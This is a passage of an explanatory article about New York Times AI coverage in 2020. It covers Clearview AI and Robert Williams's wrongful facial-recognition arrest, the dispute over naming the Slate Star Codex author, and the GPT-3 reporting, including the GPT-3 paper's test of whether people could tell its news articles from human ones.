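# The New York Times on AI in 2020: facial recognition, Slate Star Codex, GPT-3 and Timnit Gebru

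## Facial recognition: Clearview AI and the arrest of Robert Williams, January to June 2020

In 2020 The New York Times published several reports on artificial intelligence (AI) that people still cite, and another of its articles became news before the paper published it. Three reporters did most of this work: Kashmir Hill, who wrote about privacy; Cade Metz, who covered AI research; and Daisuke Wakabayashi, who covered Google. Farhad Manjoo wrote about technology as an opinion columnist, whose job is to argue. The opinion section has separate editors from the news section, where reporters must keep their own views out of their articles.

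Most of the AI in these stories uses neural networks, which are mathematical systems that learn a task by adjusting many numbers to fit examples. Given enough photos of faces, a neural network can learn to tell whether two new photos show the same person.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, analyzed Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI, though worries about control, ethics and jobs had grown in the later years. Hill's two reports from the first half of 2020 were about how the police were already using facial recognition.

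### How a facial recognition search works

In a facial recognition search, software compares a photo of an unknown face, called the probe image, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. The probe image is often a still from a security camera.

A neural network first turns the face in the probe image into a list of numbers, which lawyers tend to call a "faceprint." Two photos of the same person should produce similar numbers. The software stores a list for every photo in the database, scores how close each one is to the probe image's list, and sorts the photos by score. Then a person, usually a police analyst, looks through the top results and decides whether to pass any to a detective.

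The software returns a ranked list of candidates rather than a single match. The right person can be anywhere on the list or missing from it, as the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, explained to a federal court in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). In the Detroit case behind that brief, the search returned 73 candidates. New York's police system produced 200 or more per search, according to an expert statement published by NACDL (2019), an association of defense lawyers.

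A false match is a search result that shows a different person from the one in the probe image. Searches of large databases produce many of them. If one non-matching photo in a million scored high enough to appear in the results, a search of Michigan's 49 million photos would yield about 49 false matches, and a search of Clearview's 3 billion would yield about 3,000. That rate is only an illustration, and real rates depend on the algorithm, the photo and the threshold. Many police systems also show a fixed number of top results, so the list fills up even when the culprit is not in the database.

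Detectives like big databases because a larger database is more likely to include the right person, but it is also more likely to include an innocent person who looks very much like the suspect. Analysts are supposed to catch these false matches, but they are not very good at it. The ACLU brief cites research by the psychologist David White and colleagues in which people choosing from candidate lists made errors about half the time.

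### Clearview AI

Police had been running facial recognition searches for almost 20 years, mostly on mug shots and driver's license photos. Clearview AI, a small New York start-up, searched photos from the internet instead. The New York Times published Hill's investigation of the company, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, on January 18, 2020.

She had begun reporting in November 2019 after an emailed tip with police documents attached. The company's website gave a Manhattan address that did not exist. Its only employee on LinkedIn, a sales manager named "John Good," was the founder, Hoan Ton-That, using a false name. Nobody returned her calls for a month, so she took a train to the Bronxville office of one of the company's investors and met two of the firm's people on their way in. They told her who had built the tool and who was paying for it.

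Hill also asked police officers to run her own face through the app. They got no results, even though she had many photos online. One officer told her that Clearview had phoned him within minutes to ask why he was uploading a Times reporter's photo, and the company then shut off his account. Ton-That later laughed and blamed the missing results on a "software bug." When he ran the search himself in front of her, it brought up photos of her that she had never seen. The episode, probably the article's most original finding, showed that a private company could watch whom the police were looking for and change the results they saw.

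The reliability of the other findings varies with their source. Two outside researchers, Beryl Lipton and Freddy Martinez, had obtained emails from police departments through public-record requests. The Times analyzed the app's code and found that it could work with augmented-reality glasses, which Ton-That acknowledged as a prototype. He also did not dispute that scraping photos from Facebook and other sites broke those sites' rules ("A lot of people are doing it"). But the two most quoted numbers, more than 3 billion images and more than 600 law enforcement agencies, came from Clearview, which declined to provide a list of customers. Hill attributed both numbers to the company, but people who repeat them often leave out the attribution.

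Clearview said that its tool found matches up to 75 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often the matches were the wrong person. No independent body had tested the app. Clare Garvie, who studied police use of facial recognition at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that there was no data to suggest the tool was accurate, and that the size of its database increased the risk of mistaking one person for a lookalike.

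Officers who used Clearview's app were enthusiastic about it. The Indiana State Police identified a gunman within 20 minutes from a bystander's video. The man had no driver's license and no adult arrest record, so a search of government photos would have missed him. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, ran old dead-end cases through the app and identified more than 30 suspects. Investigators in a child abuse case found a man's face in the mirror of a stranger's gym photo. David Scalzo, whose firm had invested in Clearview, argued that the law could decide what was legal but that nobody could ban a technology. The law professor Eric Goldman warned that a rogue officer or a hostile government could use such a tool to stalk or blackmail people, and Woodrow Hartzog of Northeastern University wanted facial recognition banned altogether. The two sides mostly agreed on the facts, and a more effective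 app would strengthen both arguments.

According to the article, Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general working for Clearview, had advised police departments in a memo that they did not need to tell defendants about a Clearview search, as long as it was not the only basis for a warrant. Withholding such information later became a legal problem in a Cleveland murder case, where police hid their use of facial recognition from the judge who approved a search of the suspect's home. The trial judge threw out the evidence from that search and prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio, which supported the ruling and noted that Clearview's results come with a disclaimer about reliability.

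By February 10, 2020, Facebook, Twitter and Venmo had demanded that Clearview stop using photos from their sites, and New Jersey had barred its police from using the app. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the ACLU in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. The company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide and, for five years, to all Illinois agencies, including the police. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved an unusual class settlement. Because Clearview lacked the cash to pay the people in the photos, they received a claim on 23 percent of the company.

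Neither settlement shut the service down. By 2025 Clearview advertised more than 60 billion images, about twenty times the 2020 figure, and its customers still included local police forces and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In November 2021 Hill reported that Clearview had placed among the top 10 of nearly 100 vendors in a federal test of searches through millions of photos. That result answered part of Garvie's objection, but it does not show how often officers who search billions of faces with a bad photo identify the wrong person.

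### The arrest of Robert Williams

Hill's next big story, The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), was about that kind of error in a much more ordinary system. Published on June 24, it described how Detroit police arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed in his lawsuit, gives more detail, but these are one side's allegations, and the city settled before a trial could test them.

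In October 2018 a man in a red St. Louis Cardinals cap took five watches worth $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. Katherine Johnston, who worked for a loss-prevention contractor, reviewed the store's video and sent a copy to the police. Five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police uploaded a still from the video as the probe image for a facial recognition search. The still was dark and blurry, and the cap hid part of the man's face.

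The state's system ran two algorithms, one from the Japanese company NEC and one from Rank One Computing of Colorado, over 49 million photos. Each would have produced its own row of results with confidence scores. Williams's driver's license photo was among them, and the examiner sent it to Detroit as an "Investigative Lead Report." Bold capitals at the top warned that the document was not a positive identification and not probable cause for arrest. (Probable cause is the evidence that US police need before they can arrest someone.)

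The ACLU complaint adds, as the article did not, that the photo that came up was from an expired license, and that Williams's newer license photo, also on file with the state, did not come up as a likely match. A detective who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the lead. But the report showed neither the confidence score nor the other candidates, and according to the complaint nobody in Detroit asked for them.

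Detectives then put Williams's picture into a lineup of six photos and showed it to Johnston, who picked him. She had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the same video the police had. The complaint alleges that a detective had already told her about the facial recognition match, that she held a still from the video next to the photos while choosing, and that the lead detective stood nearby. His warrant request, written the same day, described the search result as a "hit" and left out that Johnston was not an eyewitness.

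On January 9, 2020, officers handcuffed Williams on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, in an interrogation room, he held the still up to his face. He told Hill that one detective said to the other, "I guess the computer got it wrong." But they kept him in custody until that evening, for a total of 30 hours. Two weeks later, the prosecutor dropped the case in a way that allowed the office to charge him again.

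The software returned a false match, but false matches are a normal part of its output, the probe image was poor, and the report carried a warning in capitals about how not to use the result. The police work that followed turned the match into a case against Williams. A salesperson had talked with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, according to the complaint, but never took part in a lineup, partly because Shinola did not want its staff to have to appear in court. No one checked where Williams had been. He had posted a video to his private Instagram account while driving home from work at around the time of the theft.

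The department told The New York Times that it "does not make arrests based solely on facial recognition," and that the investigator had also reviewed video, interviewed witnesses and held a lineup. But the lineup depended on the facial recognition search. Johnston was choosing between a man whom software had selected from 49 million photos for his resemblance to the thief and five men whom detectives had picked by hand, so her choice added almost no independent evidence to the search result.

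Detroit also told Hill that since July 2019 it had used facial recognition only for violent crimes. The complaint dates that rule to September 2019. Either way, officers arrested Williams over a nonviolent theft months after the rule took effect, because nobody had gone back to check the older leads.

The prosecutor, Kym Worthy, responded quickly to the article, saying that Williams could have the case and his fingerprint data expunged. In a fuller statement carried in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, she said that her office should never have issued the case on the basis of the police investigation. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police earlier that June, before the article appeared, during the protests over racism in policing. Hill called their announcements largely symbolic because police mostly bought from other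 companies.

### What the accuracy studies measured

Williams is Black, and Hill discussed his arrest in the context of AI bias, meaning errors or offensive output that affect some groups more than others. Hill reported that a federal study of more than 100 systems, including algorithms from NEC and Rank One, had found that African American and Asian faces were falsely identified "10 times to 100 times" more often than Caucasian faces.

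The factor of 10 to 100 comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software. It applies to one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveler with a passport. The study examined 189 algorithms and treated one-to-many matching, the kind of search police run, separately. For these searches, NIST used FBI mug shots and found higher rates of false matches for African American women in particular, though not with every algorithm. Some of the most accurate algorithms, including one from NEC, showed no detectable difference between groups.

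So the sentence in the Times was too broad for Michigan's system. According to the ACLU complaint, NEC had not submitted anything to the part of the study that measured false match rates in this way, while both of Rank One's algorithms misidentified Black people far more often than white people. This doesn't show that the software that picked out Williams was unbiased. NIST used good photos and left out stills from surveillance video, and the complaint cites later research in which harder images widened the gaps between groups. A fair reading is that the study gave strong grounds for suspecting bias in a search like Detroit's but didn't measure its size, which a single wrongful arrest can't show either.

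*Gender Shades* (2018), the other study often cited in this debate, is even further from police searches. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later worked at Google, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software had to label each face as male or female. It mislabeled up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Because the software was classifying gender and not identifying people, the study contains no false matches in the sense used here. It is good evidence that companies were selling face software without checking how well it worked on dark-skinned women, but it is the wrong paper to cite for the error rate of police searches.

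### Later arrests and rulings

Hill had written that Williams's case might be the first known account of its kind, and Garvie told her that it was surely not the first to happen. Hill confirmed this in December 2020, when she reported that Nijeer Parks, a New Jersey man, had spent 10 days in jail in 2019 after a false match, almost a year before police arrested Williams. Detroit police had also arrested another man, Michael Oliver, based on a false match and a photo lineup.

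Williams's own lawsuit ended in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, but the new rules for the police matter more. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) reads in places like a list of what went wrong in his case:

- Police may not hold a lineup on the basis of a search result alone, and a search result plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. Two supervisors must sign off on the independent evidence.
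- The lineup may not reuse the photo that the search found. Witnesses see one photo at a time, say how confident they are, and may not hear that facial recognition pointed to anyone.
- Analysts must record the quality of the probe image, and how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up. In Williams's case that would have exposed the newer license.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get a warrant.

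The ACLU calls these rules the best in the nation, but it also negotiated them. The rules are right to target warrants, because a requirement about what a warrant must contain is harder to ignore than a disclaimer. Detroit's detectives ignored a warning in capital letters in 2019, and the ACLU of Maryland found that police had received similar warnings in most of the known wrongful arrests.

It binds only Detroit, though, and wrongful arrests have continued. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches as of June 2026. The man in the title, Robert Dillon, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place. Much as in Detroit, police had a search result and a restaurant employee who picked him from a lineup. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over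 AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps of Tennessee sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, in September 2026 after six months in jail over bank fraud that she says she did not commit.

Fifteen cases is few compared with the number of searches police run, and the true number is almost certainly higher. The ACLU brief cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations using facial recognition and found that police routinely did not tell defendants it had been used. People who don't know that a search led to their arrest can't report a false match. Without a count of all searches and their outcomes, nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases.

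Courts have started to rule on when such an arrest is illegal, and so far the answer seems to depend on the lineup. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition falsely matched her and a witness then picked her photo from a lineup. In 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit against the officer because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The ACLU had argued in its brief that a lineup built around a lookalike could not supply probable cause.

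In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky reached the opposite result in a case with different facts. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been jailed over a bad check that someone else had tried to cash, and he accused the detective of relying on facial recognition alone. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit or, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to a Reuters report relayed by ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case still has to be decided on the evidence.

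The Kentucky ruling might not have helped Williams, because his file contained a lineup as well as a facial recognition match. Detroit's settlement would have helped him, and the court can enforce it until June 2028.

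## The planned article on Slate Star Codex and the deletion of the blog, June 2020

Two days before The New York Times published Hill's report on Robert Williams, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, to stop the paper from printing his surname. Cade Metz had been working on an article about the blog and its readers. The Times published the article in February 2021, and people who worry about AI still argue over it.

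### The blog and its readers

The psychiatrist wrote as Scott Alexander, his first and middle names. He started the blog in 2013 and wrote 1,557 posts, many of them very long, on medicine, politics, statistics, AI and many other subjects. The blog had about 600,000 page views a month, according to Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who wrote "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media" for The New Yorker in July 2020.

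Slate Star Codex was the main public meeting place of the Rationalists, a community that had grown around blogs such as LessWrong. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ran LessWrong from 2009. Rationalists try to train themselves out of common errors in reasoning. They attach probabilities to their beliefs, bet on them and check how often they were wrong. Many of them worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and LessWrong was an early forum for that argument. Many also support effective altruism, a movement that tries to find which charities do the most good for each dollar.

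Rationalists also discuss subjects most people avoid, including genetic differences between races and sexes. Alexander let people with far-right views comment on his blog, within limits, because he thought it better to refute such ideas than make them forbidden knowledge. In 2013 he wrote 30,000 words against the neoreactionaries, a group who wanted to bring back feudalism and racial hierarchy. Lewis-Kraus thought outsiders were right to criticize some of these conversations, though they made up a small part of what Rationalists talked about.

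A technology reporter had good reasons to be interested in Slate Star Codex. Its readers included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. In March 2020, Alexander also told readers to prepare for a possible coronavirus catastrophe and concluded from the medical literature that masks probably helped, when US health authorities were still advising against them. According to *A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021), Metz said in June that this early warning was part of why he wanted to write the piece. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew many Rationalists, spent hours helping Metz find people to interview.

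### From the deletion to the article

On June 22, 2020, Alexander replaced the whole blog with a single post. He wrote that a Times reporter had described the planned article as a "mostly positive piece" but had discovered his real name and was going to print it (Alexander, 2020). He reasoned that without a blog there would be no story, and he asked readers to complain politely to the paper's technology editor. Lewis-Kraus found it hard to believe that an experienced reporter would promise a positive article, but Metz declined to comment on the record, so at the time the public had only Alexander's version.

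Within hours Balaji Srinivasan, a former venture capitalist, named Metz on Twitter and told people in tech to stop talking to the Times. Angry messages followed, including between hundreds and thousands of emails to the editor, for which Alexander later apologized. More than 7,500 people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer and Altman, signed a petition asking the paper not to print the name. A Times spokeswoman, Eileen Murphy, would not discuss an unpublished article. She told Keys that the paper aims to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can about influential people (Keys, 2020, *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow his anonymity*).

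Some of Alexander's supporters decided that the Times was punishing him for his opinions. Lewis-Kraus, who had written for the paper's magazine, called that idea ludicrous and thought editors had probably applied a flexible policy clumsily. He also suggested that Alexander may have deleted the blog because he feared a reporter would soon find a fair reason to criticize him.

By August the old posts were back online. In January 2021 Alexander returned with a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and gave his full name, Scott Siskind. The Times had told him it would publish his name, and he wrote that he went public so that he would no longer live under that threat. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space," followed on February 13 and used his full name. Doxxing means publishing identifying details that someone wants kept private, so the Times did not dox Alexander by printing a name he had already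 made public, though people often say it did.

### The argument over the name

Alexander's main objection was about his patients. Psychiatrists are taught to reveal little about themselves, so that patients can project their own conflicts onto them. In *Still Alive*, the January post on Astral Codex Ten, he described a professor who took home a photo of his children because a patient had asked about it. A blog with a thousand opinions reveals much more than a photo. He also feared for his safety. He had received death threats, and he lived with ten housemates, including an infant and a three-year-old. One angry reader had already posed as a dissatisfied patient and contacted his clinic to try to get him fired.

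His supporters added that the Times had let others keep their pseudonyms, including the podcaster Virgil Texas, the artist Banksy and a member of the Islamic State.

Metz gave his side in March 2024, in a conversation that the Rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Davis asked what public interest there was in Alexander's surname. Metz answered that Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and that a paper writing about someone leaves out facts only for a really good reason, such as the person being in a war zone. He said that whether the article would break the ethics of psychiatry was "his issue, not mine," referring to Alexander. Metz had found the name in less than five minutes, and he thought the Times would fail its readers if it left out something so obvious.

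Alexander's influence is a good reason to write about him, but it doesn't explain what readers would learn from his surname. Metz could have described the blog, its author's job and its famous readers without it. One commenter under the interview gave a better reason for naming him, which is that patients might want to know their psychiatrist has controversial opinions. But that would matter more in an article about his work as a doctor.

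The war zone test is also stricter than the Times's actual practice. Keys quotes a 2017 article by Philip Corbett, the paper's standards editor, who wrote that no guidelines could cover every situation. Corbett's hard cases included people "naïve about the impact publicity could have on them." Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander in sympathy after the deletion, and each explained the rule on names differently. The editors therefore had a choice, and if Metz told Alexander that policy gave him no choice, he was wrong.

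Metz's five-minute search led from the blog to Alexander's real name, but it didn't show that a patient who searched for the name would find the blog. Alexander had tried to prevent that. Years earlier, an interviewer for a psychiatry job had found a previous blog under his real name and asked whether it made him unprofessional. He didn't get that job or any training position that year. So he deleted the old blog, started again under a pseudonym and left some older pages online for casual searchers to find. He admitted that his security was terrible against anyone determined, and a few trolls had identified him. But a Times article with both names in it would probably have led any curious patient to the blog.

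Some of what he feared happened, mostly before the Times published anything about him. More than half a million people read his deletion post, and trolls spread his surname. Callers tried to get him fired. His employer was tentatively willing to keep him, but he left, partly because he doubted that he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure. He reported no physical attack, and he soon had his own practice and a blog that earned him a good income. He admitted that his protest caused much of the attention, so these events can't show what would have happened to him or his patients if the article had run in June 2020 without a protest.

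Alexander also conceded in January that he had no especially strong arguments about his job or the threats. Anonymity made him feel safe and comfortable, and he thought the paper should have to justify taking that away. That seems like the right argument. He had shown that losing his anonymity would do real harm to his work, if not put him in grave danger, and Metz never named a benefit to readers that depended on printing his surname. In *The Framers and the Framed*, on The Scholar's Stage, Tanner Greer wrote that Alexander could not have stayed both a psychiatrist and the leader of an online community for long, but should have been the one to choose when to stop.

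### What "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" reported

In the published article, Metz called Slate Star Codex "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and the center of a group that re-examined the world "through cold and careful thought." He reported that the blog's commenters included white supremacists and neo-fascists, and that it had linked to Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings on race had become popular with white nationalists. Aaronson was annoyed that the article left out the early warnings about the coronavirus.

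Metz introduced Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher." He wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, founders of the AI lab DeepMind, shared the Rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and therefore felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson complained that this made a concern for safety sound sinister, and that Metz had left out the established AI researchers, such as Stuart Russell, who credit Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety. Aaronson was right about the omission, but Metz had also found that fear of AI was one of the reasons people gave for building it, which is important for understanding the AI industry.

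Aaronson concluded that the article made no false statements but misled through word choice and omission. But it did misstate the argument of a 2017 memo by the Google engineer James Damore. Metz wrote that the memo attributed the low number of women in technical jobs to biological differences, "not anything else." Damore had written that such differences "may in part explain" it, as Robby Soave pointed out in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*. Metz also wrote that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander did so in 2014, about a specific group he accused of bullying, but by 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context.

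Whether one blog could be a window into Silicon Valley depends on who counts as part of Silicon Valley. In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, the economist Noah Smith estimated what share of the Bay Area's roughly 387,000 tech workers could have read the blog. About 8,000 people had answered its 2020 reader survey. Even if the true readership was four times larger and every reader worked in Bay Area tech, readers would make up 8.3 percent of those workers. Only about 40 percent of the survey's respondents worked in computing.

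Smith's numbers are good evidence against the idea that ordinary programmers got their politics from Alexander, but they are little evidence about the industry's leaders. One of those leaders, Altman, called the blog essential reading among "the people inventing the future." In *Weekend reading*, the journalist Eric Newcomer thought it reasonable to look for clues in such a blog because tech leaders were so vague about their politics. But a leader can read a blog without sharing the views of its worst commenters, and Metz offered little evidence that any leader shared them. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) took the link between tech titans and the far right seriously but still called Metz's article a mess because he had put Slate Star Codex at the center of that link.

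Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. A month earlier he had thought that nobody at the paper bore him ill will, at least at first, and his only evidence of a plan to punish him was a warning from unnamed people "in the know." He had also heard that the Times started interviewing his critics after the deletion. But a reporter has good reason to ask harder questions when a man deletes a popular blog and thousands of people defend him. Metz told Davis that the deletion had made it "super clear" how influential Alexander was.

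### The sentence about Charles Murray

The most disputed passage in the article is two sentences long. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and I.Q." Metz added that in another post Alexander had pointed out that Murray believes Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Most readers would conclude that Alexander agreed with Murray about race.

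The first post, from May 2016, was called "Three Great Articles On Poverty, And Why I Disagree With All Of Them." Alexander reprinted its paragraph about Murray in his reply. The paragraph matches a copy that another blog, Assistant Village Idiot (2016), made at the time, so it has not changed since. In it, Alexander wrote that he and Murray both doubted a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code, and both favored a guaranteed basic income. A follow-up the next month, Slate Star Codex's *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree With Each Other* (2016), opened with a study of Swedish lottery winners.

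In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander called his agreement with Murray "unrelated" to race and accused the paper of "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood." He was right that the paragraph doesn't mention race, but he made it sound tamer than it was. He had also written that neither he nor Murray would "reduce all class differences to heredity," and that Murray was probably not hopeful about the trucker's children either. So the two men agreed that heredity explains part of why some people are poor, which is a controversial view. But that view is about class, and the post doesn't support the claim that Alexander shared Murray's view of race. Metz's description of the second post said only that Alexander had pointed out what Murray believes.

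Metz told Davis that what he wrote was true and that people could interpret it in different ways. He said that Alexander and his community often discussed race and intelligence while "dancing around" the subject, and that a lot of the reporting behind the story was not published. Some commenters under the interview agreed with him on the substance. One argued that Metz had hinted at something true about Alexander's opinions and had merely cited embarrassingly weak evidence for it. Others replied that a true conclusion doesn't excuse misleading evidence, and that if Metz lacked the space to support such a damaging claim, he should have left it out.

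Those critics have the better argument. Newspaper readers can't weigh reporting they never see, and the links Metz gave them don't support what he implied. He had other material. Lewis-Kraus had already reported that in 2017 Alexander placed himself on the "hereditarian left," people who think that genes matter a lot in human affairs but that society should act as if they didn't. In Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, Matthew Yglesias said it was easy to find Alexander being truly controversial about race, and quoted a post in which Alexander calculated that the bus fares of Black Lives Matter protesters would have saved more Black lives if spent on fighting malaria. Metz could have quoted a passage like that and let readers judge it.

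Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and a Rationalist, had a similar complaint about how Metz paraphrased her. He wrote that she felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters of the blog, and that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right." Piper told Davis that they had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She had said that journalists should find out what is true instead of just quoting one person on each side, and suggested checking the blog's reader surveys or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz replied that he had gone over everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterward. Both accounts could be accurate, but Metz's paraphrase left out the question the statistics were supposed to answer, which made a sensible suggestion look silly.

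### Metz and the Rationalists after 2021

Aaronson first wrote that he would talk to Metz again, but changed his mind two days after the article came out. By 2024, people in Davis's circles were advising one another to avoid Metz as "unusually hostile and untrustworthy," even if they were happy to speak to other journalists. Metz still covered AI for the country's most influential newspaper, so people who followed this advice also gave up a chance to correct him. Davis met Metz at a protest for a pause in AI development in February 2024, heard the advice afterward, and interviewed Metz that March anyway.

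On August 4, 2025, Metz published "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion," about Lighthaven, a Rationalist conference campus in Berkeley, and the Secular Solstice, a Rationalist winter ceremony. He wrote of Rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I." In the audio commentary, he said that many in Silicon Valley expected, without hard evidence, that AI would soon match the human brain, and called this "an argument based on faith."

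Davis challenged both phrases eight days later, in a conversation he published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. He said that Rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that a reporter could call these arguments wrong or uncertain but not faith. Metz answered that nobody knew how to get from current systems to an AI that could destroy humanity, that general readers needed to know this, and that many people in the community used religious language themselves.

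Metz had a point about the community, since a group that holds its own solstice ceremony invites the comparison. But he had applied the word to their concerns about AI, and Davis could support those with measurements. The research group METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down. He also said that such trends were logarithmic, not exponential. Davis didn't challenge this, but anything that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially. The trend continued, and by December 2026 AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who expected rapid progress in 2025 had more than faith to support their view, though this doesn't prove that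 AI will turn on humanity.

Davis also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and who puts the threat to humanity's existence at more than 50 percent. Hinton hadn't picked up his fears from Rationalist blogs. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure, answered that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him. That's a good reason to report that experts are divided, but Metz had described only one side in the language of faith.

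## GPT-3 in an opinion column and a news article, July to November 2020

Between the deletion of Slate Star Codex and Metz's article about it, The New York Times published two pieces about GPT-3, a language model from Sam Altman's company OpenAI. Manjoo wrote an opinion column in July 2020, and Metz wrote a news article in November. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next or a missing word in text. GPT-3 predicts the next word, so it can write.

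### How GPT-3 works

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May. The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about 0.7 words each. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software compared those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusted the network's numbers, called parameters, to make that token more likely. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

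GPT-3 had nearly the same structure as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About four fifths of them came from web pages, most of the rest from books, and about 3 percent from Wikipedia.

GPT-3 surprised researchers with how well it did at few-shot learning, in which a language model does a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. Earlier models usually needed thousands of examples and extra training for each task. To get GPT-3 to correct grammar, the researchers showed it one bad sentence, "I eated the purple berries," followed by the corrected version, and then gave it more bad sentences in the same format. The most natural way to continue such a text is with another correction, and GPT-3 turned "The patient was died" into "The patient died." It also made mistakes, such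 as dropping the word "cheap" when it corrected a sentence about a man renting a house cheap.

Brown and colleagues didn't know whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognized tasks from its training. They suspected the answer varied by task.

### Could people spot its news articles?

The researchers also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from newser.com, gave GPT-3 three other news articles as examples, and had it write about 200 words for each title. Around 80 people in the United States took a quiz in which each title came with either the real article or GPT-3's. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine."

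Excluding "I don't know" answers, people were right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other groups were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest version of GPT-3 and 86 percent with a model the researchers had made bad on purpose, so inattention can't explain the result. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, people were again right 52 percent of the time.

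This is better evidence than any of the demonstrations in the Times, because software chose the outputs and nobody could discard the failures. But the test measured whether short articles sounded right, not whether they were true. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the title and subtitle, so it made up the details, and readers who could check them would probably have done better. Results also varied widely between articles. Only 12 percent of judgments were right for GPT-3's account of a split in the United Methodist Church, against 61 percent for a rambling piece about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo.

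### Manjoo's column

Manjoo's column, "How Do You Know a Human Wrote This?", appeared on July 29, 2020, and Gulf News also ran it as *Artificial intelligence*. By then, OpenAI had let a few hundred developers use GPT-3, and many were posting their results on Twitter. One company was building a service that turned bullet points into polite emails. Another used GPT-3 for characters in text-adventure games. The writer Stew Fortier gave GPT-3 the opening of an imaginary interview about why Barack Obama was banned from a buffet restaurant, and it continued with a confession about shrimp and crab legs.

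Manjoo had never worried about losing a columnist's job to a computer because it had never seemed possible. Now Manjoo warned other writers that "the day is nigh," and the column ended with Manjoo forced into retirement by a machine. The prediction was partly a joke and included no date.

Most of the dangers Manjoo listed, including misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays, came from OpenAI's own paper. Manjoo added that GPT-3 probably reflected the biases of the text it learned from and was bad at telling fact from fiction. Janelle Shane, who wrote a blog about AI's oddities, had given GPT-3 three sentences about whales. She could tell which of the sentences it wrote in response were original because they were "pretty much dead wrong."

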